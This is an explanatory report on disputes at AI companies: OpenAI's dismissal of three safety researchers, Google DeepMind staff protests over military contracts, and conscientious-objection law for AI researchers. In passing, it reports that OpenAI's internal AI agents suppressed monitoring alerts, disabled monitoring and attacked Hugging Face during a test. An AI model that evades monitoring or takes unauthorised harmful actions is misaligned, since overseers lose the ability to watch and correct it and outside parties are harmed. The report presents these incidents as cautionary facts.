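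OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. Its fullest public statement appeared the next day and is reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI's research leaders said in the statement that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, which implies that they did not regard the three researchers' actions as good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published the details.

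OpenAI's agreement with the letter is weak evidence that it strongly supports these proposals, since, as Mowshowitz points out, it would have said so even if it didn't. Its treatment of outside evaluators is better evidence. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. Later in October, the company said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside OpenAI, and that it would soon announce further collaborations. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. OpenAI had therefore not broken with METR by then, though this is little evidence of why it dismissed its main contact with METR.

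### What the public evidence supports

The two sides agree about much of what happened. OpenAI doesn't deny that Korbak worked with METR, and the researchers don't deny using Signal. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang admits opening the email, and OpenAI says her access to the inbox was not in itself a problem.

Each of the most important claims depends on one side's word. Only OpenAI alleges a "pattern of misconduct", a phrase reported in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed the secrets from what he sent. OpenAI could probably check both claims against its own records. All three researchers deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

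Nobody has published evidence that any of the three leaked Astra's design. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, which could mean anything from giving secrets to a journalist to discussing permitted work on the wrong app. An investigation into a newspaper leak can easily uncover unrelated breaches, which would explain why the three report such different reasons for their dismissal. But a company looking for an excuse to fire its critics could also start a broad investigation and use whatever it found.

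OpenAI might also have made an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Disappearing messages to a suspected leaker would look suspicious to a tired security team, even if every message had been harmless.

Later events supported the researchers' worries about monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But the researchers could have been right about the danger and still have broken the rules on confidential information.

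Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers directly with any specific concerns. An employer has fair reasons not to publish such details, since they may be private or secret and publishing them could lead to a defamation claim. These reasons are much weaker when only the dismissed employees would see the details. If OpenAI still hasn't told them what it thinks they did, this is probably the best public evidence for the researchers' side. It isn't conclusive, because a lawyer who expected a lawsuit might advise the company to write nothing.

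### Why pretext is hard to prove

Under at-will employment, OpenAI generally didn't need a good reason to dismiss the three researchers. To prove unlawful retaliation, an employee usually has to connect her dismissal to something she did that the law protects, and the standard of proof depends on which law she uses. None of the three had publicly announced a lawsuit by early December.

OpenAI has most of the evidence, including the email access logs, the investigators' notes and any messages in which executives discussed whom to dismiss. A researcher who loses her badge and laptop in the same afternoon can no longer look for a message giving her permission. The disappearing messages probably hurt the researchers too, because they can't produce a deleted message to show that it contained nothing secret.

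Even a state government can struggle to get OpenAI's records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Bonta is suing under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so the case is not about whether OpenAI wrongly dismissed anyone, but it could bring out internal records about monitoring, the subject the researchers were raising.

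Before the dismissals, several state attorneys general had also told OpenAI to preserve documents and communications related to the attack and to protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If OpenAI complied, some of Korbak's and Balesni's work messages should survive. The demand would have given the company an ordinary legal reason to object to disappearing messages about the attack, though it has not publicly cited this reason.

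Confidentiality rules can also give a company a pretext for dismissing critics, because the rules are broad and many people break them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of a company's 100 researchers have discussed work on an unapproved app. If the company wanted to get rid of five critics and searched their phones, it could expect to find a real breach by three of them. Everything it said about those breaches would be true, so an outsider could recognise the pretext only by learning that the company had ignored the same breach by the other 57.

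A comparison like this might be possible at OpenAI, because the investigators also interviewed other employees. The researchers' case would be much stronger if some of those employees had used Signal in the same way, never criticised the company and kept their jobs, and weaker if equally outspoken colleagues had gone through the same inquiry and stayed. OpenAI has not said who the other employees were or what it found.

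Safety work makes the rules harder to follow because some of it requires sharing information with outsiders. Greenblatt was METR's contractor on the Hugging Face logs, an employee of Redwood and a campaigner for a policy that Balesni supported. Korbak might have been right to send him a technical detail about the logs but wrong to send the same detail for use in the campaign. Their chats could easily have moved between the two subjects within minutes.

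Clearer rules would help but wouldn't remove this difficulty. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, gives METR staff access much like an employee's and encourages Anthropic staff to share information with them. It makes an exception for some categories of information, including model architectures (the models' internal designs). A model's architecture partly determines whether people can still monitor its reasoning. A researcher worried about a new architecture might therefore be unable to explain her worry to METR without breaking the rule.

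The timing of the dismissals also does little to show whether OpenAI was retaliating for the researchers' campaign or responding to the suspected leak. A dismissal soon after an employee raises a concern often suggests retaliation, but here the campaign and the suspected leak were about the same subject and happened within a few weeks of each other.

A manager may also have mixed motives. If he is tired of an employee's objections, he may judge her breach more harshly than he would a friend's, while sincerely believing that he is only enforcing the rules. Internal records might then show no plan to punish criticism, even though she would have kept her job if she had objected less.

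### Three earlier disputes

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google didn't meet them she would agree a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minority staff. Google cited the email and said it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says she had not resigned and was fired. Because the paper and many of the messages became public, outsiders could judge this dispute better than most. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had reportedly used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved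 confidential files outside the company. An employee who gathers evidence that a colleague was dismissed on a pretext can therefore give the company a reason to dismiss her too.

The closest match is OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had earlier sent the board a memo calling the company's security inadequate, and he says OpenAI told him the memo was a major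 reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he also appears to have been one of the few employees who did not sign the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, which may have been another source of friction.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president in charge of its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would allow sexual conversations with ChatGPT. She feared that it could harm some users and that the company could not reliably keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.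 Outsiders have even less evidence here than in Aschenbrenner's case, because discrimination complaints are usually private. Knowing whether she was right about the product would not show whether she had mistreated a colleague.

Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the October dismissals believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. Girish Sastry, a former employee, complained that the company "throws around vague explanations" and expects people to forget. Repeated disputes justify more suspicion, but we can't infer from them how often OpenAI invents reasons, because the press hears about a dismissal mainly when the person is well known and contests it. An employee caught selling secrets, for example, would have good reason to leave quietly.

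### How a dismissal deters colleagues

Most OpenAI employees don't know why the company dismissed the three researchers. They know that two of them worked closely with METR, that all three had spoken openly about risk, and that all three lost their jobs on the same afternoon. Thinking the researchers' account might be true is enough to make a colleague more careful, even if she isn't convinced.

The hypothetical researcher at month 18 has $2.5m of unvested equity. If she thinks sending METR a frank message adds a 1% chance of dismissal, her expected loss from sending it is $25,000, and she gains nothing personally. The three dismissed researchers probably lost a good deal of equity. Balesni and Korbak had been at OpenAI for less than two years, so if their hiring grants vested evenly over four years, more than half of each grant was still unvested.

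Their standing in the field did not protect them either. Curi, who thinks elite researchers have enormous leverage, called the dismissals a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. A junior safety researcher could reasonably conclude that she has less protection than Korbak had.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but it is what we would expect given the incentives. Mowshowitz noted that people still at OpenAI had offered no comment, but employees often avoid discussing a colleague's dismissal. OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing how often its staff raised concerns or contacted outside evaluators before and after 1 October, but it has published no such figures.

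Fear among staff would also make outside evaluators less useful. Evaluators who work inside a company still need employees to tell them which tests went badly and where the important records are. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Even if OpenAI kept its promise to admit evaluators, they could miss a serious problem because nobody mentioned it.

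OpenAI has a legitimate interest in discouraging some disclosures. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily avoid doing the same, so the cautious ones will avoid permitted conversations too. Naming the offence would reassure them, provided it was serious. If it was minor, naming it would embarrass the company, as Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal did. Without saying anything about the three, OpenAI could publish the rules the researchers asked for, with examples of what staff may tell an evaluator and which apps they may use to do it.

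## Google DeepMind staff who object to military work, 2018–2026

Google's longest-running staff protest is about who gets to use its models, whereas the three researchers OpenAI dismissed wanted that company to build its models differently. Since 2018, Google employees have signed petitions, refused tasks, occupied offices, resigned and, in London, tried to win union recognition. The first protest ended a military contract, but none of the later ones has.

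### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In spring 2018, while Google was supplying software for it, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which was due to expire the following March. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) credits the letter and the resignations with forcing Google out of the project.

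Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had also refused to build an air gap, a security feature that keeps one customer's data physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, but management postponed it. This is the clearest success for conscientious objection in the dispute. The task was specific, and Google apparently could not or would not give it to someone else.

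Google also published a set of AI principles that June. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Employees who wanted Google to have no military customers therefore got only part of what they asked for. Google also decided whether a contract broke the promise, and could withdraw the promise at any time.

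Other companies took over Google's work on Maven, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that American forces have used the system for targeting in the war with Iran. The protest succeeded for employees who wanted to keep Google out of Maven, but it failed for any who wanted to stop the Pentagon from having the technology, because other companies could replace Google.

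### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. Google has said the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

Outsiders know little about what Israel does with these services. The newsletter HR NEWS summarises the main investigations. TIME saw an unsigned draft contract under which Google would charge Israel's defence ministry more than $1m for consulting, but found no evidence that the ministry used Google's cloud to choose targets. The Intercept found two state-owned arms makers on a list of bodies that must normally buy any cloud services from Google or Amazon. It also reported that special terms of service replaced Google's usual ones, and that a Google lawyer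 had warned before the bid that the company would have to accept terms favouring the government. If that is right, Google may have little power to stop a use its staff find unacceptable.

An early opponent of Nimbus, Ariel Koren, accused Google of retaliating against her. Fortune (2022) reports that the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law, investigated and dismissed her case. Google said its own investigation had found no retaliation.

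On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the following days. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protests, puts the total at about 50. A Google spokesperson said the company had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was directly involved in disruption inside its buildings, but some of those dismissed said many of them had never entered the occupied offices. Dismissed workers complained to the labour board, but nobody has reported an outcome.

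A month later about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, its leaders had reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google later merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, and it sells the resulting models through its cloud business.

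Staff also signed letters, which disrupted nobody's work but achieved no more than the sit-ins. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind software developer said that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and that the communications team gave "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings.

Another DeepMind engineer questioned sales to the Israeli military in emails, flyers and internal forums. The engineer is taking legal action, claiming Google unlawfully dismissed them for doing so, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. If the claim is true, Google has punished staff for criticism as well as for occupying offices.

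### The end of the pledge and the Pentagon contract

Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google's principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they no longer list anything that Google will refuse to build.

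In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* describes the terms, citing The Information. The agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to control or veto the government's decisions. The Pentagon would therefore decide how much oversight was appropriate, and Google might never learn of that decision because the work is classified.

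More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's AI agreement with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had been trying to prevent it for months. After federal officers shot dead at least two people in January, he began by asking Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration and border agencies, he writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He went on to seek ethical commitments that would hold under pressure from the Pentagon. His efforts failed and he resigned, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

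After Anthropic refused such terms, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia reached agreements similar to Google's.

### The union drive in London

By then some DeepMind staff in London had decided that petitions were not enough. In spring 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige management to negotiate with their representatives. The union says 98% voted in favour but has not said how many members took part, so we cannot infer what most of the office wanted.

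In early May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them for at least 1,000 staff tied to the London office. They gave it 10 working days to agree or accept mediation. The workers made five main demands:

- Google should stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore the promise it had removed in 2025.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
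- Each employee should have an individual right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.
- Management should recognise the two unions.

The individual right to refuse would change what one researcher can do more directly than any other demand. It would protect conscientious objectors even if Google kept every military contract.

On 19 May, Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The Communication Workers Union expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot of staff (*Google AI Workers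 to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

As of 1 December 2026, the union ballot had not taken place. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that it will cover about 1,200 people and that the union will win if more of them vote yes than no. The organisers hope that over half the office will vote. If 601 people voted and 301 of them voted yes, the union would win with the support of about a quarter of eligible staff, and management could still doubt that it represented the rest.

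Winning the vote would not necessarily give staff a say over military contracts. DeepMind's management argues that a union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. In May it described the unions' request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The arbitration committee can force an employer to bargain only on these subjects, so management's argument is strong if the unions have to rely on the committee. But Google could agree to discuss more, and it could write a right to refuse military work into its employment contracts without recognising any union.

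CWU and Unite had already tried to organise Google's wider British workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cited the mass layoffs of 2023 and complaints about pay and grievance procedures, and did not mention weapons. The two unions applied to the arbitration committee, which published a decision in November 2025. But in May 2026 DeepMind said that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union.

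A different union, Prospect, reached an agreement with Google in November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement lets Prospect hold meetings in Google's offices and recruit among about 7,000 British employees, but it excludes DeepMind (UA.News, *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*). It does not give Prospect the right to negotiate on behalf of any employees. Google said it had signed to comply with new employment legislation, which gives unions a right of access to workplaces.

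### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer, joined DeepMind in London in 2023 and left on 20 October 2026. Her project used machine learning to help power grids route electricity more efficiently. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) reported for The Intercept that she resigned over the company's current military contracts, not over fears of an AI apocalypse. She later gave an interview to Democracy Now!, and HR NEWS quotes both the article and the interview at length.

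Liguori told Democracy Now! that she learned about Nimbus in 2024 because Google fired the American protesters. The dismissals, which may have frightened other employees, drew her into the dispute. London had no organised opposition at the time, so she wore a hoodie supporting Palestine to the office. During her maternity leave she followed the news from Gaza and considered not going back. Then a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with the union organisers and No Tech for Apartheid, and she returned to work and organised for another year.

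In February 2026 she helped arrange a demonstration outside the office. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. This let her avoid openly refusing to work, but one engineer's absence had very little effect on Google. By October she had concluded that petitions could not succeed, and she told Democracy Now!, "We should have gone on strike this year."

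Liguori said she worked in a "good" area of the company. Nobody had asked her to build anything for an army, so the individual right to refuse would not have helped her. Moving to another team would not have helped either, since she already had the kind of job a sympathetic manager might offer an objector. She felt she could not keep telling people that DeepMind built AI to benefit humanity while the company was, in her words, "complicit in a genocide".

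Israel strongly rejects the accusation of genocide, which a United Nations commission of inquiry has also made. Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians. It says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, gives staff dedicated channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Liguori said she was certain that armed forces had used Gemini in war but acknowledged she had no exact list of its uses.

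She feels complicit whether or not an army ever used her research on power grids. Useful civilian projects make DeepMind look better and help it recruit idealistic people, much as safety research can. The developer who spoke to The National said colleagues who had joined to do worthy work, such as predicting the weather, now felt betrayed.

People who work on Gemini itself have a more direct problem. An engineer who makes the model better at interpreting images improves it for both hospitals and armies, and she can't withhold the improvement from one customer. A right to refuse would help someone whose manager asks her to adapt Gemini for a particular military system, but it would do little for most of the people who make the underlying model unless they could stop working on Gemini altogether.

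Many of Liguori's colleagues do not share her view. She told The Intercept that staff broadly supported limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagreed about military use in general. Many accepted that Western countries needed to defend themselves against Russia and China. An employee who accepts this might sign a letter asking for human control of weapons but would have no reason to join a strike against all military work.

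Liguori's departure did lead Google to make one concession by relaxing a lifelong ban on criticising the company. She told the BBC that her contract contained the ban. On the same day, 21 October, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month over military work, published the clause from his own agreement. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said he had raised it in a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. By 3 November Google had removed the lifelong restriction from contracts for new employees.

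As with OpenAI's exit agreements, publicity quickly led to a change after a private complaint had not. Existing staff still have the clause in their contracts, though Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering changing those too.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not later

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had much direct leverage and had succeeded by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth to the company. A protest can therefore fail because it causes too little trouble or because the company would lose too much by giving way.

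| Protest | Scale | What Google would have had to give up | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations | A small contract that was about to expire | Let the contract lapse and published the weapons pledge |
| Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | Dozens of employees | Its share of a $1.2bn contract | Kept the contract and dismissed 28 to 50 people |
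| DeepMind letter, 2024 | About 200 signatures | All its military contracts | Kept them |
| Pentagon letter, 2026 | More than 600 signatures | Its classified agreement with the Pentagon | Kept it |

The size of the protest explains part of the difference. About 5% of Google's staff, or 4,000 people, signed the Maven letter. The company has more than doubled since then, so the 600 who signed in 2026 were only about 0.3%. But the 2024 DeepMind letter also had support from about 5% of the laboratory, or 200 people, and still failed. Senior managers may have cared more about the number of people than the percentage.

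Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and an engineer who has seen colleagues laid off may hesitate to sign a petition. This explanation is less convincing at DeepMind, where employees told Steinhorn that there had been no layoffs in years, that researchers were hard to replace and that management worried about losing them. If strong demand for their skills were enough to win concessions, DeepMind staff should have won more than they did.

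A researcher who objects to military work also has fewer other employers to choose from, now that OpenAI and xAI have accepted terms like Google's. Anthropic refused, which made it an obvious alternative, though not for someone who, like Liguori, thinks the race to deploy AI agents is harmful in itself.

Google's management seems less tolerant of disruption than it once was. After the 2024 sit-ins, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. But many employers would treat the Nimbus protesters, who occupied offices, differently from the Maven protesters, who wrote a letter. Google is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing the 2026 letter, and it had no need to, since it could ignore the letter and keep the contract.

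The money at stake does not explain much by itself. Google's initial share of Maven was reportedly worth $9m to $15m. Nimbus is far larger, but even if Google had received all $1.2bn in one year, that would have been less than 1% of its revenue that year. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10bn, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have been unlikely to win anyway.

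How hard a contract is to leave probably matters more. Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire. The Nimbus contract had years left to run, and Google could not easily change its terms. The Pentagon agreement covers the same general-purpose models that Google sells to everyone else, and dropping it would risk a conflict with the US government.

That conflict became more dangerous in 2026, when the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave Google's managers good reason to fear that refusing would lose them other government business as well. In 2018, Google could leave Maven without comparable punishment. The fear of losing business can't explain why the Nimbus protests failed, though, since they came two years before the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

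These changes happened over the same few years, and four protests are too few to separate their effects. But Google has twice conceded when it had little to lose. In 2018 it let a small contract expire, and in 2026 it stopped enforcing a clause that was embarrassing and possibly void.

A strike would be harder to ignore than a letter. Some staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop doing work expected to improve Gemini significantly. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI models need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think one was close. Existing versions of Gemini would keep running for some time without most of their researchers, so a strike would hurt Google mainly by causing it to fall behind its rivals. That could still get management's attention if much of the team took part.

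British law would limit what the strike could be about. A union can lawfully call a strike only after a ballot, and only over a dispute mainly about employment matters, such as pay, working conditions or the allocation of duties. A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract would probably not qualify, but one for a contractual right to refuse military projects would have a better chance, because it would concern what the company can require its employees to do.

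## The legal right to refuse work on grounds of conscience

Some DeepMind staff want the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which some doctors, nurses and journalists already have. American law gives very little protection to an AI researcher who declines work but reports nothing. The best-known ruling on this kind of refusal is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), a drug research case decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey.

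### Grace Pierce and the saccharin formula

Grace Pierce, a physician, joined Ortho in 1971 and later ran one of the three main sections of its medical research department. She had signed only a secrecy agreement, so she worked at will. In spring 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing a liquid form of the diarrhoea drug loperamide for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. In late March, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the existing formula.

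According to the lower appeal court's ruling, *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation*, Pierce was also responsible for recommending the drug for clinical use. She told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would not fall, but she said she learned at a June meeting that her superiors thought she should not be promoted. She resigned the next day and sued. The Supreme Court assumed in her favour that the dispute over the drug was the only reason she lost her job.

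The judges used her case to limit at-will employment in New Jersey. They held that an employee can sue when her dismissal is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from legislation, regulations, court decisions and some professional codes of ethics, but not from an employee's personal morals. The judges illustrated the difference with earlier cases from several states. One court had let an X-ray technician sue after she refused to perform catheterisations because it would have been illegal for her to do them. Another had rejected the claim of a nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for her patients.

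Pierce lost by six votes to one. She had called saccharin controversial but had not said it was harmful, and she accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his own opinion. The majority thought the oath's promise to do no harm was too general to forbid laboratory work. They also thought she could not have hurt a patient by continuing, because Ortho could not give the drug to anyone until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed testing on people. The majority predicted "chaos" if a single doctor could decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a project went ahead.

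Justice Morris Pashman, who dissented, agreed with the new rule but thought the majority had applied it unfairly, because Pierce had prepared her case before the rule existed and was given no chance to meet it. He cited several detailed codes that she might have used, including the Declaration of Helsinki, which since 1975 has told doctors to avoid research on people unless they are satisfied that the hazards are predictable. He added that the FDA might never have learned that a safer formula was close. He also saw no reason for her to wait until the first infant was in front of her before objecting.

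Pashman's argument about chaos was stronger, because Pierce had asked only to stay out of the project, and Ortho had continued it by reassigning staff.

### A researcher who will not train a model

A researcher who refuses to help train a model because she thinks it could escape human control would probably lose under the rule in *Pierce*. Colleagues with the same qualifications disagree with her, so a court could easily treat the dispute as a difference of professional opinion. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics tells members to avoid harm, but it is voluntary and hardly more specific than the Hippocratic oath.

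Some of the majority's reasoning would help her. Companies don't need approval from any American agency before training a frontier model, and a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. She could therefore argue that, unlike Pierce, she had no later safeguard to rely on. But the lack of regulation also means she has fewer rules to cite as public policy.

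Politicians' concern about AI doesn't fill that gap by itself. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws criticised companies for rushing to build highly capable systems before solving safety problems. A court would give more weight to the laws they passed than to their letter. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it doesn't forbid them from training a dangerous model.

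She would have a much stronger case if she refused a narrower order, such as an instruction to skip a test that the company's framework had promised, because she could then point to a statute. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, require the public policy behind such a claim to rest on a constitution, a statute or a regulation. California's labour code also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law.

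Two other states give employees more protection. A 1986 New Jersey law covers employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, an activity they reasonably believe is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health or safety. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation*, the state's Supreme Court traced this law to *Pierce* and upheld the claim of an employee who had objected to the sale of petrol containing at least 5% benzene, even though the sales were in Japan. A researcher could use that ruling to argue that the law applies even when the people at risk live outside New Jersey.

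Since 2022, New York has protected employees who refuse to take part in a practice that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. This is probably the most useful general law for an American researcher who objects to working on a dangerous model. But she would have to persuade a court that a predicted loss of control over AI counts as a specific danger. The law is also less useful because most frontier research takes place in California.

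Germany's Federal Labour Court gave employees more protection in a case similar to Pierce's. In 1989 it heard the case of two research physicians who had refused to work on an anti-nausea drug after learning that their employer saw a possible use for it in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when assigning work. Judges should ask whether the employee could have foreseen the conflict when she took the job, how badly the employer needs her for the task, and whether more conflicts are likely. If there is no other suitable work, the employer may still dismiss her. Coxon would have had a weak case under this test, because he joined Anthropic to do pretraining. A DeepMind researcher who joined while Google still promised not to build weapons would have a much stronger case.

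### Religious objections

American employees have more protection if their objection is religious. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires an employer to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the employer must show a substantial burden on its business. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) said companies should take requests for exemptions from AI seriously.

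Some of these requests have succeeded. National Law Review's *When Use of Artificial Intelligence Conflicts With Employees’ Sincerely Held Religious Beliefs* describes Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer whose employer let her write code by hand, and David Durman, a Humanist whom the University of Kentucky excused from using AI in his administrative job. Both could still do their jobs without AI. If a pretraining researcher asked not to train models, OpenAI or Anthropic could easily show a substantial burden. She would have a better chance if she objected to a single project and the company could assign her to another.

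The law can also treat two people with the same fear differently. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical that AI developers bear "a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility", according to the National Catholic Reporter. A Catholic researcher could cite this to explain why her objection is religious. An atheist colleague would have to show that her moral beliefs fill a role in her life similar to a religion's, and a technical judgement that the model is unsafe would not be enough.

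British law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. Appleby's *Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace* (2026) suggests that Bermuda's law may similarly protect some non-religious objections to using AI. But British tribunals distinguish a belief from an opinion based on the information currently available. The conviction that people should never create a superior intelligence might therefore qualify, while an estimate that a model has a 10% chance of killing everyone might not, even though the estimate would be a better reason to stop work.

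Whittney Barth, a law professor at Emory University, has proposed closing this gap for people who build AI. *AI's Discriminatory and Divine Encounters in the Workplace* (Barth, 2025) considers a law modelled on the protection of health workers who object to abortion. In an interview with Van Witsen (*Q&A*, 2026), Barth said the law should cover technology workers who develop AI systems and include non-religious moral objections. *Ordinary Conscience and Pretend Offenses* (Wilson and Petersen) also discusses protecting the "ordinary conscience" that Title VII leaves out, though not for AI developers in particular.

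### Conscience clauses in other jobs

Existing laws differ in what they let people refuse and in who pays for the refusal.

| Law | What a worker may refuse | Who bears the cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion Act 1967 (Britain) | Taking part in an abortion | The health service, and colleagues who do the work instead | No right to refuse treatment needed to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury |
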